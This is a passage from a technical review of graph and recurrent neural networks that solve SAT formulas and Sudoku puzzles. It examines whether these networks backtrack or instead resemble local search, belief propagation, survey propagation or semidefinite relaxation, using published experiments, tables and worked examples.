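| Training target | Satisfiable formulas solved | Clauses left unsatisfied, satisfiable formulas | Clauses left unsatisfied, unsatisfiable formulas |
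|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable or not (decoded by clustering) | 59.2% | 1.27 | 2.62 |
| One given solution | 56.8% | 1.06 | 2.58 |
| Satisfying the clauses, with no solution given | 62% | 0.45 | 1.16 |

The last column, which covers unsatisfiable formulas, is the most informative for this question. These formulas have no solution to switch to, yet the clusters of the network trained on a single bit still give an assignment that violates only 2.62 clauses on average. A variable's more frequent sign accounts for about 58 percent of its occurrences in such a formula, so by a rough calculation, a majority vote on each variable's signs would violate about 13 clauses. The network trained directly on solutions does hardly better than the one trained on a single bit.

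Hůla and colleagues found further evidence in failed runs. They averaged the vectors of the true literals across many solved formulas, and did the same for the false literals. After a failed run on a new formula, they fixed the variables whose vectors were close to either average, simplified the formula and ran the network again.

Hůla and colleagues tried this on 5,000 satisfiable formulas with 40 variables. With 16 random starts per formula, the network solved 4,442. Fixing the confident variables and running it again solved 274 of the other 558. With 32 random starts and no fixing, the network solved 4,457, only 15 more than with 16. Any solution found in the second run includes all the values fixed beforehand, so in about half of the failed cases the network had a correct partial solution that the clustering of the whole formula did not reveal.

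Both groups start the vectors from random numbers, which the original NeuroSAT does not, and Hůla and colleagues also cut them from 128 numbers to 16, so their networks may behave differently from the original before a solution appears. In their plots of a 30-round run, the true and false literals gradually form two clusters, but they say the different method they used to draw these plots makes the final clusters more distinct. Running the original network and counting the violated clauses after every round would be more convincing. Mojžíšek and colleagues did count them this way, but for a network trained on assignments. The number fell very fast at first and then slowly.

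Even if the same is true of the original network, its variables may not become fixed one after another. An assignment that violates only one clause can differ from every solution in many variables. The number of violated clauses could therefore fall gradually while most variables still become fixed in rounds close together at the end. Both readings would then be partly right, because the network would reach a good approximation early, but few of its values would be final before the switch.

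In their experiments with partial solutions, Mojžíšek and colleagues also built a version of their network that refines an assignment over several runs, and they applied unit propagation to its confident values after each run. If the network already drew all the consequences of its confident values, this step should add little.

Combining the network with unit propagation raised accuracy on 40-variable formulas from 88.4 to 94.2 percent. These figures count every unsatisfiable formula as correct. The share of satisfiable formulas solved rose from about 77 to 88 percent. This suggests that the network misses some consequences that unit propagation finds. But the combined procedure also tries up to three confidence thresholds, backtracks when a contradiction appears, and calls the network again. Mojžíšek and colleagues do not separate the effect of these retries from that of unit propagation.

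### NeuroCore

A year after the NeuroSAT paper, Selsam and Bjørner (2019), in *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions*, trained a simplified NeuroSAT called NeuroCore to predict which variables occur in an unsatisfiable core. They trained it on more than 150,000 unsatisfiable formulas, with a label for every variable. NeuroCore runs for only four rounds and outputs a score for each variable instead of a truth value.

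The solvers in Selsam and Bjørner's experiments normally score each variable by its involvement in conflicts, with recent conflicts counting more, and guess a value for the variable with the highest score. The researchers replaced these scores with NeuroCore's at intervals, every 100 seconds for MiniSat. On 400 problems from a 2018 solver competition, MiniSat then solved 205 within the time limit instead of 187. The number solved rose from 186 to 206 for Glucose and from 161 to 170 for Z3.

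Those gains probably have little to do with the network. When Selsam and Bjørner gave Glucose random scores at the same intervals, it solved as many competition problems as it did with NeuroCore's scores. They had first reported that random scores did serious harm, but a programming error had caused that result. The network did help on a set of 303 hard scheduling problems, where Glucose solved 20 percent more with NeuroCore's scores and 2.5 percent fewer with random ones. NeuroCore's training data included easier subproblems of these problems.

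So a network of this kind can provide useful information after four rounds, without finding a solution. That doesn't settle the doubt about the original NeuroSAT, because NeuroCore has a different training target and predicts which variables to guess rather than their correct values. The solver also still does all the unit propagation. Before each call to NeuroCore, it removes the variables it has fixed without guessing, and it does not pass on its current guesses.

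Selsam and Bjørner also tried predicting truth values. They trained the network on one known solution per formula, so the label was arbitrary for any variable that could take either value. MiniSat then favoured the predicted value whenever it guessed. They saw some signs that this helped, but the signs were too weak for them to continue.

Selsam and Bjørner suggest training only on values that are logically forced, which avoids arbitrary labels. The clauses that a solver learns from contradictions would supply plenty of examples. The clause (¬x3 ∨ x5) from the earlier run supplies two, because x3 must be false whenever x5 is false, and x5 must be true whenever x3 is true. Unit propagation draws exactly these conclusions from the clause, so this training would directly reward a network for imitating unit propagation. They report no experiment with this proposal.

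## When a network revises a value, is it backtracking?

Both networks can change a digit or truth value that appeared in an earlier round. These revisions look more like local search, a family of methods that start with a complete but faulty assignment and repair it bit by bit. The published runs don't support reading the revisions as withdrawn guesses, which is how a backtracking solver changes values.

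### What backtracking requires

A backtracking solver records a guess, detects that the guess led to a contradiction, and restores the state from before the guess. Restoration is the easiest of these steps to look for in a trace. In the seven-clause run described earlier, the solver guesses that x3 is true, deduces a value for x4 and reaches a contradiction. It withdraws both values and tries x3 false, while x1, x2 and x5 keep their values. Backtracking thus removes a guess along with its consequences and keeps everything older. If one variable changes while the values deduced from it remain, the solver has not restored the earlier state.

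Decoded assignments can't fully show whether a network is backtracking, because they give every variable a value in every round and never show one as unassigned again. A researcher would have to look at confidence instead. If the Sudoku network were backtracking, several cells that had each settled on one digit would spread their probability again over the candidates they had before the guess. In NeuroSAT, a group of literals would move back towards the zone near zero where values still change.

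Neither network has a separate store for earlier states, but their vectors have room for some of that information. Saving a Sudoku cell's domain takes only nine yes-or-no facts, and each cell has a hidden state of 96 numbers plus a memory vector. So the design doesn't rule out backtracking, but the network would have to learn all of it from examples.

Some newer systems leave guessing and backtracking to an ordinary program around the network. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), a network removes candidates from a Sudoku, and the program guesses by picking a random cell and its most probable digit. After a conflict, the standard version restarts from the original puzzle. Other versions store the last 64 guesses and the state before each one, and return to one of those states. For the model with the fullest results, none of the backtracking versions was more accurate than restarting.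 With restarts, 1.76 percent of the network's eliminations removed the correct digit, compared with 3.87 to 16.67 percent with backtracking.

Part of that increase comes from the backtracking versions spending more time working from a wrong guess. But the result also suggests a problem for any network that might learn to backtrack. A classical solver's deductions are always correct, so only its guesses can be wrong. A network can remove the correct digit without guessing, so returning to its latest guess may not undo the error.

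### How the assignments change

Li and colleagues compared graph neural networks with both backtracking and local search. After every round, they decoded an assignment and counted the different assignments the network had produced so far, the variables that had flipped since the previous round, and the clauses the assignment violated. They did this for a NeuroSAT trained to predict satisfiability, and for a NeuroSAT and another graph network, GGNN, both trained to satisfy the clauses directly.

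All three flip many variables in the early rounds, as the number of violated clauses falls sharply, and few in later rounds. Once few or no violated clauses remain, most settle on a single assignment or keep making very small changes. A network can also settle on an assignment that still violates some clauses and then have trouble leaving it.

The NeuroSAT trained on satisfiability behaves much like the other two. This is further evidence that its assignment improves before its votes switch, although Li and colleagues started it from random vectors, while the original started from learned ones.

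For this network, some of the early flipping may come from the decoder. Clustering gives two opposite assignments in each round, and Li and colleagues used whichever satisfied more clauses. Early in a run, when the clusters have little to do with truth values, the better assignment could easily change from one round to the next, and nearly every variable would then count as flipped. The networks trained on assignments avoid this problem because they have an output for each variable, but their flips follow the same pattern.

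A backtracking solver would leave a different record of changes, because it keeps revising values until it finds a solution or has no guesses left to undo. Any contradiction can make it withdraw a large group of values, even late in the run. A network that settles on a faulty assignment either doesn't detect the contradiction or doesn't act on it. In principle, it could still be searching in parts of its vectors that the decoder ignores, but nobody has found such a search.

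### GSAT

Li and colleagues think the pattern resembles GSAT, a local search algorithm that Selman, Levesque and Mitchell published in 1992. GSAT works as follows:

1. Give every variable a random truth value.
2. For each variable, count the clauses that would be violated if only that variable flipped.
3. Flip the variable with the lowest count. If several tie, choose one of them at random.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no clause is violated. After a set number of flips, start again with new random values.

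The four-clause formula from the explanation of unit propagation, (a), (¬a ∨ b), (¬b ∨ ¬c), (c ∨ d), shows how this differs from backtracking. Suppose all four variables start out false. One possible run is:

| Variable flipped | a | b | c | d | Violated clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | false | false | false | false | (a), (c ∨ d) |
| c | false | false | true | false | (a) |
| a | true | false | true | false | (¬a ∨ b) |
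| b | true | true | true | false | (¬b ∨ ¬c) |
| c | true | true | false | false | (c ∨ d) |
| d | true | true | false | true | none |

GSAT changes the variable c to true and later back to false, but this is not backtracking. GSAT recorded no guess, and a and b keep the values they received after c became true. A backtracking solver that withdrew its guess for c would have withdrawn those values too. In a trace of c alone, the two cases look the same.

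Li and colleagues also note that GSAT flips one variable at a time and breaks ties at random, whereas the networks flip many at once and can get stuck.

Flipping many variables at once can keep a method from ever reaching a solution. For example, if x1 and x2 are both false in the clauses (x1 ∨ x2) and (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2), flipping either one solves the formula, but flipping both violates the second clause. A method that keeps flipping both will alternate between these two assignments forever. GSAT avoids this by picking one of the two at random, while a network has to rely on some difference between their vectors.

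When it works, though, changing many variables together makes a lot of progress in one round. Li and colleagues limited Sparrow, a more modern local search solver, to 32 flips and compared it with NeuroSAT after 32 rounds. On satisfiable formulas with 40 to 200 variables from the generator for NeuroSAT's training data, Sparrow solved 1.64 percent and NeuroSAT 37.25 percent. The limit severely restricted Sparrow, because these formulas have 118 variables on average and 32 flips can change only about a quarter of them. Without the limit, Sparrow solved every satisfiable formula in the benchmark, taking 0.013 seconds on average for this group.

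### Random starting vectors

Local search usually begins with a random assignment. To imitate this, Li and colleagues replaced the learned starting vectors with random numbers in training and testing. No score changed by more than 1.24 percentage points across two networks, two tasks and four sets of formulas. They conclude that the networks have learned a way of solving that uses the graph's structure, instead of a fixed representation of each formula.

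That fits local search, but a network can have similar averages from different starts and still solve different formulas each time. The experiments of Hůla and colleagues suggest that this happens, since their simplified NeuroSAT solved far more Sudoku formulas with 32 random starts than with one. GSAT's restarts help for the same reason.

### The learned-clause test

Li and colleagues also directly tested the comparison with backtracking. They ran a conventional solver, CaDiCaL, on each formula and added up to 1,000 of the clauses it had learned from contradictions. These clauses follow from the formula, so they don't change its solutions, but they let a backtracking solver finish in only a few steps. Li and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned something like clause learning should handle these formulas well, even if it was trained only on formulas without the added clauses.

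The caption for their results seems to have the two training sets reversed. It attributes the higher scores to networks trained on plain formulas, but the text reports that training with learned clauses brought large improvements, and their conclusion depends on those improvements.

The next table follows the text and adds scores on plain formulas from elsewhere in their paper. It gives the percentage of satisfiable formulas solved by the NeuroSAT trained to satisfy clauses. SR is the generator for NeuroSAT's original training data, and in 3-SAT every clause has exactly three literals.

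| Formulas | Plain in training and testing | Learned clauses in testing only | Learned clauses in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR, 10 to 40 variables | 79.79 | 83.28 | 85.05 |
| 3-SAT, 10 to 40 variables | 80.59 | 81.04 | 83.50 |
| SR, 40 to 200 variables | 37.25 | 45.51 | 51.95 |
| 3-SAT, 40 to 200 variables | 41.61 | 16.52 | 39.00 |

Li and colleagues compare the last two columns and conclude that networks trained on plain formulas may not have learned to do clause learning. In the first column, however, a network that had never seen a learned clause solved more SR formulas when it received some, with a gain of about eight points on the larger ones, so it could make some use of them.

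On the larger 3-SAT formulas, adding learned clauses cut NeuroSAT's score from 41.61 to 16.52 percent and GGNN's from 35.95 to 14.75 percent. Learned clauses make these formulas easy for a solver, but even when the networks were trained with them, both scored slightly lower than they did with no learned clauses at all.

The collapse may have little to do with search. A network trained on plain 3-SAT has been trained only on three-literal clauses, whereas learned clauses can be much shorter or longer. SR formulas already mix clause lengths. The larger 3-SAT formulas also average 513 clauses, so up to 1,000 more can nearly triple their size. NeuroSAT adds up the messages from all the clauses containing a literal, and the sums could become far larger than any in training. The small 3-SAT formulas show no loss even though they also have only three-literal clauses, but they are easier, so the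 solver probably learned fewer clauses from them.

A control experiment could separate these explanations. It would add the same number of clauses, with the same lengths, that follow from the formula but don't help a solver, such as existing clauses with extra literals. If the score fell just as far, the unfamiliar input would be the cause. Li and colleagues do not report such a control.

It is also unclear what the test measures. In the earlier seven-clause example, the solver learned the clause (¬x1). If the formula includes that clause from the start, unit propagation sets x1 to false and reaches a contradiction without guessing. Learned clauses replace backtracking with propagation, so a network that does badly on formulas that include them may just be poor at unit propagation.

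NeuroSAT appears to predict satisfiability much better when its training includes learned clauses. It classified all formulas correctly in three of the four groups and 96.78 percent in the fourth. But the learned clauses may reveal the answer. The SR generator normally prevents such shortcuts by producing pairs of nearly identical formulas, but the solver's record of learned clauses reintroduces one. For an unsatisfiable formula, the record leads up to a contradiction, and a network could learn to recognise that ending without learning to search.

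Li and colleagues also tried to teach the networks to represent a formula the same way with or without learned clauses. This changed the scores by less than one point in either direction. One possible reason they mention is that clause learning adds clauses during the run, while the network's graph stays fixed.

### Revised digits and failed Sudokus

The printed run of the recurrent relational network shows very little revision. Once a cell has settled on a digit in one of the grids, it never shows a different digit in a later one. The closest thing to a retraction is the small 2 mentioned earlier, which reappears beside the 8 in r9c6 at step 8 and is gone by step 12. That is a single faint digit, and no group of cells around it became undecided again. The puzzle can be solved without guessing, so it is a poor test for backtracking.

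Harder puzzles would be more informative, and the network solves some of them. All-different consistency with row-and-box constraints solved 85.51 percent of Simonis's 17-clue puzzles without guessing, while the network of Palm and colleagues solves 96.6 percent of a different set of 17-clue puzzles. If the two sets are about equally hard, the network solves at least 11 percent of the puzzles that this strong form of propagation does not solve. It might combine constraints more thoroughly, test values one at a time as in shaving, or favour a likely digit and correct it later. Traces of the network on these puzzles could help show which it does.

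Palm and colleagues link to an animation of a failed puzzle, but they do not discuss it or describe what the failed grids have in common. Each puzzle has only one solution, so any other complete grid must repeat a digit in some row, column or box, or change a clue. A backtracking solver would not stop at a grid with such a visible contradiction.

Krishna and colleagues confirmed this for a later recurrent network, which failed on 469 of 1,000 puzzles, each time producing a full grid that broke the rules. They then kept the network's four most probable digits for each empty cell and ran an ordinary backtracking program to search among them. It solved 223 of the failed puzzles. With two or three digits per cell, the search helped only slightly. The network's output therefore contained useful alternatives that the network had not used to repair its own grid. However, the search program also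 contributed to this result, since it could solve Sudokus without any network.

Studies of other recent networks do report retractions, but not after contradictions. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recurrent network from 2025. On very hard puzzles like those in its training data, it never altered a grid after solving it. When only one row or one cell was missing, it often found the solution within a few steps and then overwrote it with wrong digits, keeping the solution in only about 75 percent of such puzzles. A correct grid contains no contradiction, so backtracking would not change it. Adding easier versions of the puzzles to the training data fixed this. On hard puzzles, the error typically fell quickly, stayed level for many steps, and then either dropped suddenly to zero or never reached it. Some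 failed runs settled on a wrong grid and others kept changing. Ren and Liu call this behaviour guessing, but they do not report that the network records a guess or returns to an earlier state.

They also found that the average error over many puzzles falls smoothly, even though the error on a single puzzle does not. The gradual decline in violated clauses that Li and colleagues plotted could hide similar jumps if their curves are averages.

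A network might detect contradictions without acting on them. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, trained simple classifiers to read from the same model's internal state whether a row, column or box broke the rules. By the last step, the classifiers were about 90 percent accurate. But removing the directions in the state that the classifiers relied on harmed the model's answers no more than removing random directions did, so this experiment gives no evidence that the model uses this information.

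Another of their experiments comes close to forcing the network to restore an earlier state. They replaced the part of the state that holds the developing solution with its version from a different step. Inserting a later version early slightly improved accuracy. Going back to an earlier version late in the run reduced accuracy on average, although it may have helped on individual puzzles where the network had gone wrong.

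### Hard random formulas

*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* compares such networks with classical heuristics on random formulas, whose difficulty depends on the number of clauses per variable. Large random 3-SAT formulas almost always have a solution below about 4.27 clauses per variable and almost never above it. For 4-SAT, where every clause has four literals, the limit is about 9.93. Formulas just below these limits are especially hard.

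The benchmark includes NeuroSAT and a newer, related network, QuerySAT. It uses a NeuroSAT trained to satisfy the clauses, because a version trained on known solutions did much worse. Both networks run for twice as many rounds as the formula has variables. Both classical methods in the table are local searches. Simulated annealing flips random variables and accepts harmful flips less often as the run continues. Focused Metropolis search picks a random violated clause and considers flipping a random variable in it.

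| Method | 3-SAT solved | 4-SAT solved | Seconds per 3-SAT formula | Seconds per 4-SAT formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.48% | 47.52% | 14.57 | 24.91 |
| QuerySAT | 92.38% | 66.57% | 134.43 | 322.53 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.75% | 82.61% | 1.82 | 13.04 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98% | 95.15% | 1.83 | 3.80 |

The percentages cover formulas with up to 256 variables for which at least one method found a solution. Extra-long runs of the focused search found most of these solutions, so the percentages may slightly favour that method. The times are for formulas with 1,024 variables. The hardware listed for them includes no graphics processor, and the networks would probably run faster on one.

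The networks fall further behind on larger formulas. The benchmark estimates how many clauses per variable each method can handle as formulas grow. For 3-SAT, NeuroSAT handles about 3.8 and the focused search 4.2. For 4-SAT, NeuroSAT handles at most 8.1, while the focused search handles 9.8.

When NeuroSAT fails, it usually comes close. On the 3-SAT formulas it could not solve, it left an average of 0.72 percent of the clauses violated, which would be about eight clauses in a formula with 256 variables near the limit. The focused search left 0.61 percent on the formulas it could not solve. Both averages include the roughly 13,300 of 42,000 formulas that no method solved. Many of these probably have no solution, so even a perfect solver would leave some of their clauses violated.

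The focused search doesn't backtrack either. It accepts any proposed flip that doesn't increase the number of violated clauses, and it sometimes accepts flips that do. For 3-SAT, the probability of accepting a flip is 0.37 if it adds one violated clause and about 0.14 if it adds two. This lets the search leave an assignment that no single flip can improve, without recording a guess or restoring an earlier state. The lack of backtracking alone therefore can't explain why the networks solve fewer of these formulas.

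## Which other algorithms do the networks resemble?

Local search always works on a complete assignment, while the networks compute with vectors that change gradually. Several older algorithms also compute with continuous quantities and turn them into digits or truth values only at the end. Among these, researchers have compared the networks mainly with belief propagation, which passes probabilities over a similar graph, and relaxations, which replace each truth value with a number or a vector and improve it in small steps.

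### Belief propagation

Belief propagation estimates how often each value of a variable occurs among the solutions of a problem. If a formula has four solutions and x is true in three of them, the correct figure for "x is true" is 0.75. Variables and constraints exchange messages, and each message contains one number for every possible value of one variable. For a variable i and a constraint a on it, the rules are:

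1. n(i→a, x) ∝ Π m(b→i, x), where the product runs over all constraints b on i except a.
2. m(a→i, x) = Σ Π n(j→a, xⱼ), where the sum runs over all combinations of values that satisfy a and give i the value x, and the product runs over the other variables j in a.
3. belief(i, x) ∝ Π m(a→i, x), where the product runs over all constraints a on i.

The sign ∝ means the numbers for the different values are scaled to add up to 1. Every value starts with the same number. Rule 1 leaves out a's own message so that a constraint does not get its own information back as if it were new. If the graph of variables and constraints has no loops, the beliefs are exact, as Hůla and colleagues explain. Loops, which are common in Sudoku graphs, still let information come back by a longer route, so the beliefs are only approximations.

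For two Sudoku cells that must differ, the message about a digit in rule 2 simplifies to 1 minus the sending cell's number for that digit. A clue cell with a 7 sends 0 for the 7 and 1 for every other digit, and a cell that is equally likely to hold 4 or 7 sends 0.5 for each of them. The receiving cell multiplies the numbers from its 20 neighbours.

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Palm and colleagues liken the way their network adds up messages to the way belief propagation adds up log-probabilities. The comparison depends on the last step of their message function being linear, which lets a message contain any positive or negative number, as a logarithm can. The softmax at the output then turns sums back into products. With suitable parameters, the network could come close to running belief propagation. But most graph neural networks add up their messages, and the comparison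 covers only how the network combines messages, not what the trained messages contain.

Palm and colleagues also compare success rates on puzzles with 17 clues:

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Belief propagation, all messages updated at once | 53.2% |
| Belief propagation, messages updated in random order | 61.7% |
| A modified version of belief propagation | 92.5% |
| Recurrent relational network, 64 rounds | 96.6% |

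The network updates all its messages at once. Plain belief propagation does worst on that schedule, so the network has evidently learned something better. The table can't show whether it learned an improved belief propagation or a different method. The three belief propagation figures come from earlier papers, which may have used other puzzles, so the four-point gap between the last two rows means little.

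### Zero beliefs and arc consistency

Dechter and Mateescu proved in *A Simple Insight into Iterative Belief Propagation's Success* (2003, extended with colleagues in 2010) that belief propagation gives a belief of exactly zero to the same values that arc consistency removes. These values occur in no solution, even when the graph has loops.

This follows from the rules above, in which all the numbers are zero or positive. A sum of such numbers is zero only if every term is zero, and a product is zero only if one of its factors is. The message m(a→i, x) is therefore zero exactly when every combination that satisfies a and gives i the value x contains some other value that already has a zero. Arc consistency deletes x under the same condition. A zero also stays zero, because no later factor can make the product positive. Rule 1 ignores the message from the constraint that is about to receive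 one, but this doesn't affect the zeros, for the same reason that AC-3 can leave the pair (m, k) off its list.

How much can be deduced depends on the constraints. With not-equal constraints between pairs of cells, the zeros match pairwise arc consistency. With one constraint for each row, column and box, they match all-different consistency. For formulas, a clause sends a zero for "this literal is false" only if all its other literals are certainly false, so the zeros match unit propagation.

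A positive belief doesn't prove that a variable must take that value. In the formula (x1 ∨ x2), (¬x1 ∨ x2), x2 is true in both solutions and x1 can take either value. Unit propagation can't start here, so belief propagation never produces a zero. Its belief that x2 is true is 0.8 after one round and 0.9 after two, then settles at about 0.85, although the correct figure is 1. Its belief for x1 stays at 0.5, which is correct. Belief propagation therefore favours the right value for x2 where unit propagation finds nothing, but its belief is too low and can fall as well as rise.

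The Sudoku network never gives a digit zero probability, because softmax outputs are always positive, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Exchanging messages between neighbours is still enough to carry out arc consistency, so a network of this design could approximate it by giving impossible digits very low scores. But the trained network may not do this, and a digit with a probability of 0.001 may still be possible. The network learns its parameters from examples, and nothing forces a low probability to rest on a valid deduction or to stay low.

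One could test how well low probabilities behave like zeros by choosing a threshold, counting how often the correct digit falls below it in any round, and comparing the remaining digits with those that arc consistency leaves. In the one printed puzzle, the two sets match after the first round. Pairwise arc consistency can then remove nothing more, but the network continues to rule out digits.

Belief propagation on pairs of cells would also continue. In row 2 of that puzzle, r2c7 starts with the candidates 7 and 8, while r2c8 and r2c9 each start with 5, 7 and 8. If each cell treats its candidates as equally likely, the three cells' messages about 7 are 1/2, 2/3 and 2/3. Together they multiply the belief in a 7 elsewhere in the row by 0.22. For 5 the factor is 0.44, and for 1, 6 and 9 it is 1. All-different consistency would remove 5, 7 and 8 from the other cells outright, whereas belief propagation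 only makes them less likely, which resembles the gradual fading in the network's grids.

Zero beliefs contribute little on hard puzzles, since pairwise arc consistency solved none of Simonis's 17-clue puzzles. If belief propagation on pairs of cells solves such a puzzle, it does so through its positive beliefs, and the theorem gives no guarantee about those.

### Belief propagation on formulas

NeuroSAT also passes messages over a graph like the one that belief propagation uses. Hůla and colleagues compared one run of their simplified NeuroSAT with one run of belief propagation, which they limited to 1,000 rounds. The formulas were all satisfiable and included Latin squares, which are like Sudokus without the boxes, and circuit formulas, which encode arithmetic on fixed-length binary numbers.

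| Formulas | Simplified NeuroSAT | Belief propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 40 variables | 80.0% | 42.34% |
| Latin squares, 8×8 | 56.5% | 32.5% |
| Latin squares, 9×9 | 47.5% | 15.0% |
| Sudoku | 17.5% | 6% |
| Logical circuits | 85.2% | 0.5% |

One reason for the difference is that belief propagation estimates each variable's average value over all solutions. In the formula (x1 ∨ x2), (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2), each variable is true in one of the two solutions, so the correct beliefs are all 0.5 and don't indicate either solution. When a formula has several solutions, rounding each belief separately can mix values from different ones. Random formulas often have several, and Mojžíšek and colleagues report a median of seven for formulas with 3 to 40 variables from NeuroSAT's generator.

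That explanation doesn't work for the Latin squares and Sudokus, which have only one solution each. Exact beliefs would give that solution directly, so the failures must come from the loops in the graph. The network performs better despite having the same loops.

The usual remedy for mixed solutions is decimation. The program fixes the variables with the most extreme beliefs, simplifies the formula, and runs belief propagation again. Once no belief is extreme enough, a local search completes the assignment. Hůla and colleagues applied decimation to NeuroSAT by fixing its confident variables and rerunning the network, which then solved about half of the formulas it had failed on. Decimation should help any method whose confident values are usually right, so this result is little evidence of how the network arrives at those values, although Hůla and colleagues present it as a benefit of the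 link to belief propagation.

### Survey propagation

Belief propagation has particular trouble with random formulas close to the limit of satisfiability. Their solutions form clusters that lie far apart. Within a cluster, some variables have the same value in every solution and others vary. If a variable is fixed to true in half of the clusters and false in the other half, its average is 0.5, which doesn't help find any one solution.

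Braunstein, Mézard and Zecchina designed survey propagation (2005) for this situation. It adds a third value, "undecided", for variables that a cluster leaves free. A clause's message to one of its literals estimates the share of clusters in which the clause forces that literal to be true. To compute this estimate, the algorithm takes each of the clause's other literals, finds the probability that other clauses force it to be false, and multiplies these probabilities together. If every probability is 0 or 1, this is unit propagation. Survey propagation finds solutions for random formulas very close to the limit.

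On the formula (x1 ∨ x2), (¬x1 ∨ x2), survey propagation leaves both variables undecided, although x2 is true in every solution. Either clause could force a value on x1 only if x2 were forced to be false, which can't happen because no clause contains ¬x2. Since x1 is never forced, neither clause forces x2 to be true, and all messages become zero.

Selsam and colleagues compared survey propagation with NeuroSAT on problems about small graphs. They generated a hundred graphs from each of six random distributions, with ten nodes and seventeen edges on average. For each graph they wrote twelve formulas, which asked for:

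- a colouring with 3 to 5 colours,
- a clique (a set of nodes that are all connected to each other) of 3 to 5 nodes,
- a dominating set (nodes that between them neighbour all the others) of 2 to 4 nodes,
- a vertex cover (nodes that touch every edge) of 4 to 6 nodes.

Of these 7,200 formulas, 4,888 are satisfiable. These are the graph problems mentioned earlier, and NeuroSAT solved 85 percent of them in 512 rounds. Survey propagation on its own solved none of them. Selsam and colleagues infer that NeuroSAT is a qualitatively different algorithm from survey propagation, not merely an approximation of it.

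The results rule out a close copy of survey propagation, which would have failed on the same problems. They are weaker evidence that the network works on a different principle. Survey propagation treats a variable's other clauses as nearly independent, which is reasonable in large random formulas, where short loops are rare. A graph with ten nodes gives a small formula full of short loops. A method that handled loops better could solve these problems and still work on the same principle. The Sudoku figures show how much a modification can help, since one raised the success rate of belief propagation from 53.2 to 92.5 percent.

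Selsam and colleagues tested survey propagation on its own, but people normally combine it with decimation and local search. Their version used reinforcement messages, which gradually strengthen each variable's current tendency and so partly replace decimation, and they did not add a local search. They also report no test of ordinary local search on these formulas. If it solved most of them, NeuroSAT's 85 percent would fit their belief that both NeuroSAT and the Sudoku network of Palm and colleagues have learned forms of local search.

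Symmetry complicates the comparison further. Swapping two colours throughout a valid colouring gives another valid colouring, so averages over all solutions favour no colour for any node. NeuroSAT should have the same difficulty, because its vectors for two interchangeable colours would stay identical in exact arithmetic. Unless the formulas were written in a way that removes this symmetry, rounding errors must have grown until NeuroSAT settled on one colour. Some of NeuroSAT's advantage may therefore come from how it breaks ties. Selsam and colleagues give a single success rate for all four kinds of problem, so readers can't check whether colouring problems were harder.

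Results on random formulas, where the strengths are reversed, support their conclusion better. On the large random 3-SAT formulas of Shoham and colleagues, NeuroSAT solved everything up to 3.8 clauses per variable, 67 percent at 4.0 and 43 percent at 4.25. Survey propagation works well at these higher ratios. Since each method fails where the other succeeds, they probably differ in more than detail, although NeuroSAT's training on formulas with at most 40 variables may also explain part of its decline.

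### Semidefinite relaxation

Hůla and colleagues think that NeuroSAT turns the yes-or-no question of satisfiability into MaxSAT, the optimisation problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. One way to approximate MaxSAT is semidefinite programming, which replaces each variable with a vector of length 1. Another vector, y₀, represents "true". A variable is true if its vector equals y₀ and false if its vector points the opposite way, but during the computation the vector can point in any direction.

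For two vectors of length 1, the inner product y · z is 1 if they are equal, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are at right angles. With y₁ and y₂ for x1 and x2, the two clauses of the example have these values:

- (x1 ∨ x2): (3 + y₀·y₁ + y₀·y₂ − y₁·y₂) / 4
- (¬x1 ∨ x2): (3 − y₀·y₁ + y₀·y₂ + y₁·y₂) / 4

When both vectors represent definite truth values, each expression is 1 if its clause is satisfied and 0 if it isn't. The two expressions add up to (3 + y₀·y₂) / 2. The terms with y₁ cancel, so y₁ can point anywhere. The sum reaches its maximum of 2 when y₂ equals y₀, which makes x2 true and satisfies both clauses.

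A solver starts from random vectors and adjusts them until the sum stops growing. It then rounds each vector to true or false, for example by the sign of its inner product with y₀. For clauses of at most two literals, rounding with a random dividing plane satisfies on average at least 87.8 percent as many clauses as the best assignment. If the formula is satisfiable, the vectors tend to form two well-separated clusters, as NeuroSAT's do.

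To see whether the similarity goes further, Hůla and colleagues generated several hundred random formulas with two literals per clause. After each NeuroSAT round, they computed the semidefinite sum from its literal vectors, scaled to length 1, using the average vector of the true literals as y₀. The sum rose over the rounds and levelled off somewhat below the value a semidefinite solver reached. When they had a solver improve NeuroSAT's final vectors, most of the gap closed. In the formula they plotted, the inner products with y₀ changed most, so their estimate of y₀ may have caused part of the gap.

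The rise in the semidefinite sum is weaker evidence of a resemblance than it might appear. Once the vectors lie in two opposite clusters, the sum is close to the number of satisfied clauses, so any method that gradually satisfied more clauses with such vectors would raise it. For example, GSAT would raise the sum in most steps if each truth value were written as y₀ or its opposite.

Hůla and colleagues also trained their network on a loss derived from a similar vector relaxation that handles clauses of any length. It classified about 73 percent of formulas correctly, compared with about 85 percent when trained on a single bit per formula, whether it is satisfiable. Adjusting the vectors directly to lower the same loss, without a network, gave about 65 percent. The network trained on satisfiability evidently does something more effective than directly lowering this loss.

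A semidefinite problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a point that is better than its surroundings but worse than the optimum. Mojžíšek and colleagues point out that their networks do get stuck at such points, and that different random starting vectors can lead to different results. They conclude that whatever quantity the networks improve is not convex.

### Relaxing MaxSAT with numbers

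A simpler relaxation gives each variable a single number p between 0 and 1, the probability that it is true. If the variables are independent, a clause fails with a probability equal to the product of its literals' probabilities of being false. For the example formula:

- (x1 ∨ x2) holds with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).
- (¬x1 ∨ x2) holds with probability 1 − p₁(1 − p₂).

The expected number of satisfied clauses is their sum, 1 + p₂. It rises steadily as p₂ goes from 0 to 1 and doesn't depend on p₁. With p₂ = (1 + y₀·y₂) / 2, this is the same expression as the semidefinite sum.

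The two relaxations differ on (x1 ∨ x2), (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2), which require exactly one variable to be true. If both numbers are 0.5, the expected number of satisfied clauses is 1.5, and changing either number alone doesn't improve it. The semidefinite sum is (3 − y₁·y₂) / 2, which reaches 2 when the two vectors point in opposite directions, wherever y₀ lies. Vectors can therefore represent "x1 and x2 differ" before either variable has a truth value.

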